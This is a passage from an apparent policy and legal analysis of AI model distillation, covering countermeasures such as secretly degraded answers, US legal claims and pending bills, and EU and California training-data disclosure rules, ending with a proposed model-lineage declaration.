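Both papers tested students straight after distillation, but a serious developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues added that step, altering the teacher's answers at three strengths that reduced its accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At 10% and 30%, the students almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers, and did better than if they had never been distilled. At 86% the damage lasted, but the teacher was also giving very bad answers to everyone.

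Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. Their student model had only half a billion weights, so the result may not hold for large models. On present evidence, though, providers can't count on antidistillation sampling to stop a rival that can afford reinforcement learning.

### The US advice to alter answers secretly

A provider could avoid harming most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory, but news reports differ about how much suspicion is enough. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice covers "high-confidence" malicious requests, while MeriTalk reports in *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* that providers should act when they suspect distillation.

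According to Help Net Security, providers that suspect a distillation campaign can vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes, or send the requests to a weaker model without saying so. Once a campaign is confirmed, they can alter the answers without telling the operator. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs and can make them less accurate.

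Varying the route to a correct answer does little harm. Secretly switching a customer to a weaker model is much more serious, and by Help Net Security's account a provider may do it on suspicion alone. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. For example, a law firm that runs contracts through an API around the clock could easily match the agencies' indicators. The firm would quickly complain if the provider blocked it, but if it were secretly given a weaker model, it might miss a clause and blame its own staff.

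Secretly altering answers therefore requires a lower false-positive rate than blocking does. In the example with 1,000 hostile requests per million, just over half the altered answers would go to honest customers. To reduce that share to 5%, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, one-twentieth of the rate in the example.

Independent evaluators are especially likely to attract suspicion, because they send thousands of systematic questions. An evaluator who unknowingly tested a weaker model might report that the real one couldn't help with a cyberattack when it could. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider can't warn someone who is testing its service as an ordinary customer without its knowledge.

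The secrecy affects other customers too. Once a provider adopts the policy, anyone who gets a poor answer may wonder whether it was deliberate, and the provider has no easy way to prove that it wasn't. It could limit the damage by publishing how many accounts receive altered answers, letting an outside auditor check the decisions, and telling customers afterwards if it altered their answers by mistake.

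The case for altering answers secretly is that a distiller who gets an error message knows to try something else, while one who gets bad answers may waste months training on them. But NSA, CISA and FBI also say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers have no such checks, so they may be more likely than distillers to keep relying on altered answers.

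## Deciding whether a distillation was permitted

Distillation doesn't break any rule by itself, so an investigator who has established that one model was distilled from another still has to find out whether the developer was allowed to distill it. That depends on how the developer got the outputs, what terms it agreed to and which country's law applies.

Suppose an American provider doesn't sell access in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models. A Chinese developer pays a reseller in Singapore, which has opened 500 accounts under false names. The developer collects a million answers, including some reasoning traces that the provider tries to hide. It fine-tunes a coding model on them and sells the result. Under US law, the provider could try at least five claims.

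| Claim | What the provider must prove | The developer's strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The developer agreed to the terms and broke them, causing a loss | Only the reseller agreed to them |
| Copyright infringement | The provider owns copyright in the answers, and the developer copied them | No person wrote the answers, and the provider gave its customers any rights in them |
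| Trade-secret misappropriation | The developer used improper means to get valuable information that the provider had taken care to keep secret | The provider sold the answers to anyone who asked |
| Unauthorised computer access | The developer got into a system that was closed to it | The accounts worked, and the provider's servers answered |
| Fraud | The developer took part in a scheme to get money or property by lying | The reseller paid the bill, and answers aren't property |

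### Contract terms and the reseller

Contract law is the most direct way to decide whether a distillation was permitted. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without permission. Google's terms for its Gemini API have contained a similar rule. Providers revise their terms and often have different ones for consumers and businesses, so an investigator needs the version that applied to the accounts the developer used, on the day it collected the model's answers.

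In the example, the reseller accepted the terms when it opened the accounts, but the developer may never have accepted them. The provider could argue that the reseller was acting as the developer's agent, or that the developer knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract. Evidence that the developer's staff wrote the requests or asked for the false accounts would support both arguments. A developer that only bought a file of old transcripts from a data vendor would be much harder to hold liable.

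LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, is a useful comparison. hiQ's contractors had opened fake accounts to view profiles. In 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, partly through those accounts, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, which the developer in the example may not have done.

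The developer could also argue that the provider is using a contract to control copying that copyright law permits. A similar argument succeeded in 2024, when another federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold X users' public posts. The argument is weaker for a customer who personally promised not to train a competing model, because the provider is then enforcing that promise rather than claiming rights against everyone.

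Even after a clear breach, the provider might recover little money. If the reseller paid full price for the million answers, the provider has already received its fee. Its remaining loss is the business it lost to the student model, and to calculate that loss, it would have to show how much the answers improved the student. It would then have to collect the money, which is easier if the developer has American assets. Risky Business quotes Anthropic's reminder to lawmakers that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that the company does business in the United States.

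### Licences that allow distillation

The same training would be lawful with a different teacher model, such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in open-source software, and its documentation expressly allows customers to distil R1 into other models. A developer that trains on R1's answers therefore needs no further permission from DeepSeek.

Permission can change from one version of a model to the next. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The licence for Llama 3.1, released three months later, allowed this on condition that the name of any resulting model that was distributed begin with "Llama". An auditor who knows only that a student model learned from "Llama" can't tell whether Meta allowed it.

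A licence also covers only the rights that the licensor can grant. DeepSeek can permit the use of R1's answers, but it can't waive OpenAI's rights, if OpenAI has any, in text that reached R1 through its base model. A developer that trains on R1's answers has made no promise to OpenAI about them, so OpenAI would have no obvious contract claim against that developer.

### Copyright in a model's answers

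Copyright doesn't depend on a contract, so it could apply to a developer that bought the answers from a vendor. But the answers may have no copyright owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author and rejected an attempt to register a picture that listed a machine as its only author. A customer who writes much of the text or substantially edits it may own that contribution, but automated requests for coding solutions involve little human writing or editing.

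Even if some answers qualified for copyright, the provider would probably not own it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have assigned customers whatever rights the companies have in the output. The companies did this so that businesses could safely use the answers, but it now also gives distillers a good defence. Suing over copyright in the model itself would not help either, since the distiller never copied its weights or code.

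Where copyright does exist, training a competing product on the protected material is risky. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge rejected the defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without consent. Ross had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw, and the judge considered it important that the two products competed. But human editors rather than a model had written those summaries, and Ross appealed the ruling.

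### Trade secrets

An ordinary answer is not a trade secret, because the provider shows it to the customer. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify. Encrypting them is evidence that the provider tried to keep them secret, and defeating the encryption could count as improper means. A trade secret claim might therefore cover only a small part of the developer's training set.

The provider could also argue that a million answers together reveal a secret that no single answer does. Compulife, which sells software for comparing insurance prices, won a similar case. Anyone could look up a quote on its website, but competitors used a program to collect millions of them. An appeals court held in 2020 that taking so much of the database could be misappropriation even though every quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment in Compulife's favour. But Compulife could point to an existing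 database, while a model composes its answers on request, so the provider would have to say exactly what secret the collected answers reveal.

The developer would reply that US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. That defence is strongest for someone who bought access honestly, and the 500 false names weaken it. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) points out that it is also hard to prove a link between the outputs a developer took and the abilities of its model. The tests for output ancestry can't yet reliably prove that link.

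### Unauthorised access and fraud

The main US law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account probably doesn't violate the Act just by using a model's answers to train a competing model.

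In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power, a website that displayed its users' Facebook data, broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A provider that has sent the developer a similar letter and blocked its accounts has a much stronger claim than one that has only published a list of countries it doesn't serve. The false names put the example between these cases, and a court could reasonably decide it either way.

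Using false names could also be fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a deal can be wire fraud even if the victim suffers no financial loss, so it is not a complete defence that the reseller paid its bills. But the scheme must still aim to obtain money or property, and it is uncertain whether a model's answers count as property. The provider or prosecutor would also need evidence that the developer knew about the false names.

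Huxiu adds that people outside the United States are hard to prosecute under the computer-access law. A criminal case against an engineer in Hangzhou might lead to an indictment but no trial, so no court would test the evidence.

### Competition law

The developer might use competition law to challenge the contract term, arguing that a ban on training competitors protects the provider from competition rather than from theft. In the United States, it would generally have to show that the provider has substantial market power and that the ban does more harm to competition than good. The provider would answer that rivals can hire experts, generate their own data or distill other models such as R1. That answer is less convincing if all the leading providers impose similar bans, though similar terms don't prove that the companies agreed on them. No court appears to have decided the question.

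Competition law also limits how providers can respond. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange warnings about suspicious accounts, they are competitors coordinating decisions about whom to serve. An article in Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was restricting such exchanges. Its author, who works for the Law Reform Institute, thinks that narrow sharing of technical warnings would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down. The institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Even under such guidance, an agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier than a warning that each provider checks for itself.

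### US government action in 2026

The White House science office issued NSTM-4, its memorandum on distillation, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The administration promised to share information with American AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memorandum was a policy statement, not a binding regulation, and that the administration announced no sanctions with it. The policy institute IAPS wants the government to add specific ways of holding distillers accountable. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security.

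The strongest measure under discussion was the Entity List, the US export blacklist. American companies can't ship goods, software or technology to a listed company without a licence, which the government is likely to refuse. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters story from June, reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025. The administration then held off on that listing and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and of seeking restricted chips through shell companies, so a listing wouldn't necessarily have been a finding about distillation.

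On 23 July, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". His condition was that the distillation be covert, industrial in scale and "cross the line into IP theft".

By early December the government had not publicly carried out that threat. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no listing over distillation as of mid-October. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six affiliated entities to the list, but it did so because of concern that advanced chips were being diverted to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. None of the American providers appears to have sued an accused developer,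 and no prosecution over the campaigns has become public. The House China committee did want cases referred to the Justice Department, The Straits Times reported in April in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The new restriction most likely to affect the accused companies is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already providing this computing need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A source told Reuters that the rule could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, into 2027. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, so it gives companies no incentive to stop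 distilling.

### The bills before Congress

Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the main bill on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money.

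Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but may have confused the committee's vote with one by the full House. The bill still hadn't become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for the government to pass it. Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills whose provisions lawmakers were circulating for that purpose. Huizenga's isn't among them, but the list may be incomplete.

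If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the change of control won't necessarily stop the bill from returning, since no committee member of either party voted against it.

The text matters because it would define an offence that existing law lacks. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. It must also involve at least one of three things:

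- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs

The example meets all three, but the third alone would be enough. A foreign company with an honest account in its own name could therefore face sanctions for what is now a breach of contract. In effect, each American provider would help decide what the law prohibits by writing its own terms.

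The bill would allow officials to infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing, including how they fit another model's development. These indicators aren't reliable on their own, so before imposing sanctions, officials should also have to show that training took place, or at least give the accused company a chance to produce its training records.

The bill covers foreign people and companies that target American-owned models, so it would not apply to American distillers such as xAI, which has admitted using OpenAI's models. It also would not cover the alleged distillation of GPT-oss-20b, because that model's weights are public. A foreign reseller could face sanctions if it knowingly provided accounts to get round location restrictions.

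The government would have 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks, and it would publish a list of those responsible. The president could then freeze their American assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security describes this discretion as an advantage, because the threat of sanctions gives a company a reason to change its behaviour. The committee deciding on Entity List additions would consider only attacks made after the assessment. Its deadline would fall 30 days after the assessment, so its first decisions would cover at most a month of activity and none of the campaigns alleged in 2026.

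Sanctions would also affect American companies that had done nothing wrong. Just Security warns that an Entity List designation would require cloud companies to screen their customers more closely, and that asset freezes could disrupt payments, hosting and licences for products built on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi, could be affected.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would do much less. Proposed on 22 October, it would have the government's standards agency define distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would be useful because officials now use "distillation attack" for conduct ranging from a breach of terms to a break-in.

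### What each side means by theft

American companies and officials describe covert distillation as taking property. Google said in February that it "effectively represents a form of intellectual property (IP) theft", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told lawmakers that China shouldn't advance by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", according to Newsday. Google's qualifier "effectively" is important because covert distillation fits copyright and trade-secret law poorly. It is easier to condemn the use of false accounts to gain access than the training itself.

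The Chinese government's position is closer to Bessent's than the public exchanges suggest. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official, so the Chinese side might describe the meeting differently.

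Both governments therefore accept that some distillation is legitimate and some could be theft. They disagree about both the facts and the law. Beijing says Washington hasn't proved its accusations, and neither government has said exactly where legitimate use ends. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model becomes organised collection for training, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

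Washington could test Beijing's offer with one well-documented case. China's amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, bars businesses from obtaining another company's data by fraud or by bypassing technical controls. If the US government gave Chinese regulators account records that tied a named developer to false identities, the regulators would have to act or explain why the law didn't apply. Washington may be reluctant to reveal how it obtained such records.

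### The charge of double standards

Critics object that the accusers built their own models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that music publishers are suing it for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and none replied before publication. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) also calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

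A distiller could borrow some of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training is a lawful, transformative use because it analyses "statistical relationships between words and concepts". A student model learns such relationships from Claude's answers too. But Anthropic also argued that its training doesn't prevent the sale of the original works, and a distiller selling a rival coding model would find it harder to claim the same.

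Before the settlement, the judge in the books case ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. By analogy, training on a model's answers might be acceptable while opening false accounts to get them is not. This would let Anthropic object to fraudulent accounts without contradicting its defence of training on the books. Anthropic would have more trouble objecting to a developer that bought the same answers honestly, unless it relied on its contract.

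The distiller may even have a better case than Anthropic on payment. The reseller in the example paid for every answer, perhaps at a discount, while the writers whose books were pirated received nothing until they sued. On the other hand, Anthropic had not agreed to terms with those writers and then broken them.

Accusing the model provider of hypocrisy is unlikely to win the distiller's case in court. A US judge can refuse some remedies to a company that has behaved badly, but normally only if the misconduct concerns the same dispute, and the books Anthropic took didn't belong to Moonshot or Alibaba. The accusation matters more for legislation. Congress could protect model providers from unauthorised training while leaving authors to sue for themselves, but it would have to explain why a chatbot's answers deserve more protection than the books used to train it.

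## Requiring developers to declare what a model descends from

Outsiders can seldom prove which teacher a model learned from, but its developer usually knows, so lawmakers could require developers to declare it. The European Union and California already require developers to publish information about their training data, and the EU's form mentions distillation by name. But both sets of rules let a developer keep some teachers secret.

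### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Three of the documents it requires are relevant to a model's ancestry.

| Document | Who can see it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | The parent model, the data sources and the models that generated synthetic data |
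| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The type and origin of the training data, and how the provider obtained it |
| Information for integrators | Companies building the model into their own products | The type and origin of the training data |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has to provide only the public summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15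 million, whichever is higher.

Providers write the public summary on a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). Its section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, including distillation. The provider must name the models that generated the data if they are on the market and give information about any others. A developer that trained on Claude's answers collected through fake accounts would therefore have to name Claude or publish a false summary.

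The form is much weaker on some of the other routes by which models come to depend on each other.

| Route | Section of the form | Must the provider name the other model? |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying another model's weights | Model dependencies | Yes, if the parent was already on the EU market |
| Collecting a teacher's answers | Synthetic data | Yes |
| Using a model's feedback in reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Yes |
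| Using a model to clean or label data | None | No |
| Training on a public dataset of a teacher's answers | Public datasets | No, and it must name the dataset only if it is large |
| Buying ready-made transcripts from a vendor | Private datasets | No, a general description is enough |
| Training on web pages that contain chatbots' answers | Crawled data | No |
| Relaying requests without training on the replies | None | No |

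A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, about as many as Alibaba's alleged campaign might have collected. Fine-tuning on a far smaller dataset can transform a model, so the 3% rule leaves out many of the datasets that matter most for ancestry.

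The exception for cleaning could also cover some of what Anthropic alleges about Zhipu. If Zhipu used Claude only to remove duplicates or add labels, it wouldn't have to mention this, but if it used Claude to rewrite the reasoning traces, that use arguably belongs in the synthetic-data section.

### What developers have written in their summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no published summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been meant as the required summary. On the sections covering synthetic and other data, three of these five documents scored 100% for transparency, the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, and the one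 for Phi-4 scored 9%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published summaries, but neither gives a complete list of teachers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three of the company's own models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as sources of synthetic data. It also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them. A third-party model could be a rival's chatbot or a simple translation tool.

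Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is vaguer. The form requires the names of the generating models, but Anthropic lists only types: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It adds that some of the data came from its own unreleased models. This appears to fall short of the form's instructions, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic distilled a rival's model. If Moonshot gave the same answer for Kimi K3, nobody could tell from it whether Moonshot had used Claude.

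### Fine-tuned models that need no summary

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. It then has to document only its own changes and new data.

Cursor would probably qualify as the provider of Composer 2, since its own estimate implies it used about three times as much computation as Moonshot did. Cursor's summary would have to name Kimi as the parent if Kimi was already on the EU market.

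Distilling into an existing model usually takes much less computation than training that model did. Estimates of the text used to distil DeepSeek-R1 range from about 4 to 6.4 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Training computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning Llama on R1's answers, even with several passes over them, takes well under 1% of the computation used to train Llama. DeepSeek voluntarily named both models from which its Llama-based student descends. A company that made a similar student today could normally release it in the EU without naming the teacher.

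The one-third figure is only indicative, because the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Distillation can do that with little computation, as it did with a thousand examples in the *s1* experiment. The Commission could close much of this gap by treating training on a stronger model's outputs as a reason to require a summary, regardless of the computation used.

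### A student below the compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

The guidelines approximate the number of operations needed to train a model with *P* weights on *D* tokens as 6*PD*. Generating *D* tokens takes about 2*PD* operations, because the model doesn't adjust its weights. In this made-up example, a small student learns from a teacher far above the threshold.

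| Step | Calculation | Operations | Counted towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher (500 billion weights, 30 trillion tokens) | 6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³ | 9×10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training the student (30 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens) | 6 × 3×10¹⁰ × 10¹³ | 1.8×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 20 billion tokens of answers, half of them later discarded | 2 × 5×10¹¹ × 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10²² | Yes, unless the answers are public |
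| Fine-tuning the student twice on the remaining 10 billion | 6 × 3×10¹⁰ × 2×10¹⁰ | 3.6×10²¹ | Yes |

The student's total is about 1.8×10²⁴, or 18% of the threshold. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be about nine times the threshold. The guidelines would have counted that training if the developer had built on the teacher's weights.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers makes little difference, even for a huge campaign. If a teacher that used a trillion weights per token had processed 300 billion tokens for Alibaba, that would add 6×10²³ operations, or 6% of the threshold. A distiller would also struggle to calculate this compute for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes.

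A rule requiring developers to report any teacher above the threshold and test the student's dangerous capabilities would be better than one adding the teacher's training computation to the student's total. Under the second rule, DeepSeek's smallest distilled student would carry all of R1's computation, although it scores far below R1 on hard problems. The Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its computation, but it first has to know which models to examine.

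### What California requires

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post information about their training data on their websites since 1 January 2026. Under the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers include anyone who substantially modifies a system offered to the public, for example by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers many fine-tuned student models that the EU's rules leave out.

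But it requires far less information about them. A developer must state whether it used synthetic data generation, but not which model generated the data. Even the first answer may be disputed, because the law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. Alpaca fits that definition, since its developers expanded 175 human-written examples into 52,000. A developer that collected a teacher model's solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems could argue that it falls outside the definition because the solutions don't resemble the problems.

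The developer must also give the "sources or owners" of its datasets. A regulator could read this as including the company whose model wrote the data, but the law doesn't say so. The published statements suggest that developers read it narrowly:

- OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says that the company also develops its systems "using synthetic data".
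- QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* attributes its synthetic data to "both internal and third-party models".
- Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among its sources, without naming a teacher there.

Under a sample questionnaire published by Mondaq, which distributes law firms' articles, companies that have distilled or fine-tuned an existing model are to describe only their own training content. That description would leave out the model's earlier ancestors.

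The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that AB 2013 has no specific enforcement mechanism or penalty. According to another firm, Perkins Coie, legislative analysts expected enforcement through California's unfair competition law. AB 2013 is unlikely to bring undeclared distillation to light, because a developer can comply by disclosing that it used synthetic data and say nothing about the teacher model.

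### Voluntary records

Many developers describe a model's uses, training and limitations in a document called a model card. On Hugging Face, the card can include a field for the parent model and its relationship to the new one, such as fine-tuning or merging. The field is designed for models built from a parent's weights, so developers who trained a model on a teacher's outputs usually have to mention the teacher elsewhere in the card.

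Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues, which found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card. A completed record can also be wrong, as researchers found when they tested the published training histories of several Pythia models.

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can search. Companies use these lists to find every program that contains a faulty piece of code. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, now also cover AI models and datasets. They work well for recording weight ancestry, because the parent's weights are a component of the new model. A distilled model doesn't contain its teacher, so the developer would have to list the teacher's answers as a dataset and record which model wrote them.

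### A minimal lineage declaration

A useful declaration could fit on one page. The example below is for Heron-14B, an invented model from an invented company, Larkfield. The other models named are real.

| Entry | What the developer declares | Heron-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The parent model and its exact version | Qwen3-14B |
| Teachers | Models whose answers it trained on, with versions, dates, means of access and the amount kept | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version, run on Larkfield's own computers in March 2026; 420,000 solutions, or 2.1 billion tokens |
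| Graders and editors | Models that scored, selected or rewrote training data | gpt-oss-120b picked the best of eight answers to each of 60,000 requests |
| Third-party synthetic datasets | The dataset, its supplier and the model that wrote it | 40,000 customer-service conversations from a data vendor; model unknown |
| Live dependence | Other models that answer customers' requests, and whether the developer trains on the replies | Claude Opus 5 answers requests containing images; Larkfield doesn't train on the replies |
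| Unknown | What the developer couldn't establish, and how it tried | The vendor refused to name its model; Larkfield doesn't know which models' text is in Qwen3's pre-training data |

Each entry needs an answer, even if it is "none", "unknown" or "withheld", because a blank could mean any of the three. The declaration should also link to the declarations for the parent and teacher models, so that a buyer can trace the lineage without searching for each model's documentation.

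Larkfield's customers could use this immediately. A company planning to have another Qwen model check Heron's work would learn that the two are related. A hospital would learn that its images go to Anthropic. A cautious buyer might ask Larkfield to retrain Heron without the vendor's conversations.

### Objections to a compulsory declaration

A developer may regard its choice of teachers as a trade secret. xAI sued to block AB 2013, partly by arguing that information about its datasets was secret. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed with that claim as presented. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge as accepting that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own too abstractly. The case is now on appeal, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)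 brief supports greater transparency. A teacher's name reveals much less than the prompts, the filtering rules or the data mixture, so a developer could publish the name and give a regulator the rest in confidence.

A declaration could also expose a developer to a lawsuit. If its contract forbade training on Claude's answers, for example, naming Claude would give Anthropic evidence of the breach. Developers that had broken such contracts would then have a strong reason to lie, and any that declared honestly would take the legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by keeping the means of access confidential and penalising a false declaration more heavily than an honest one. They shouldn't excuse the original breach altogether, because developers could then break their contracts and escape liability by declaring it.

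Small developers may find the paperwork burdensome, particularly if several countries require different forms. But apart from a Microsoft document whose status is uncertain, all the summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found came from smaller organisations. Those organisations may be unusually committed to openness, so their summaries don't show that every small developer could cope. A developer whose model had one parent and one teacher would have little to write, provided it kept records during training.

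A developer can't identify every model whose text appears in billions of web pages, but it can give the date of its web data, describe any filtering, and declare the rest unknown. Not knowing the source is much harder to excuse for fine-tuning data, because developers select it deliberately. If a developer doesn't know which model wrote its fine-tuning examples, it should name the supplier and state how many examples are affected.

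### Who should see and check the declaration

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Buyers, researchers and the alleged teacher's provider can all check it | Developers may answer vaguely to protect themselves |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | It can include account details, contracts and exact amounts | Buyers learn nothing, and the regulator may not check it |
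| Independent audit | The auditor can compare the declaration with training records | It is expensive, and the developer may have deleted or withheld records |
| Terms in a buyer's contract | They need no new law and can entitle the buyer to compensation | Small buyers often can't negotiate them |

These arrangements work best together. Developers could publish the names of parents, teachers and graders, and tell regulators how much they used each model and how they accessed it. Auditors could then examine a random sample of developers, plus any whose declarations conflict with other evidence. The auditors would need training records because no available test can reliably rule out an undeclared teacher, although weight tests can confirm a declared parent.

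The larger the maximum fine, the less checking is needed to deter false declarations. The Commission could fine a provider with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. If hiding a teacher were worth €6 million to that provider, the Commission would have to detect more than 10% of false declarations, and impose the maximum fine each time, to make lying unprofitable. If the maximum fine were €12 million, it would have to detect more than half.

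Buyers can require declarations by contract without waiting for legislation. The contract can require the developer to guarantee that its declaration is accurate and to announce any new parent model or live dependence on another model before an update. It can also let the buyer end the contract if the declaration proves false. A government department or large bank could insist on such terms, and its smaller suppliers and customers might benefit from the resulting declarations.

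### Warning developers about an inherited flaw

Neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act's disclosure duties require a teacher's provider to warn everyone who trained on its answers. Lineage declarations would make such warnings possible, much as bills of materials help software companies trace faulty code. The process could work like this:

1. The teacher's provider identifies the affected versions and dates, and whether the flaw lies in the weights, the answers or both.
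2. It searches the published declarations for models that descend from those versions.
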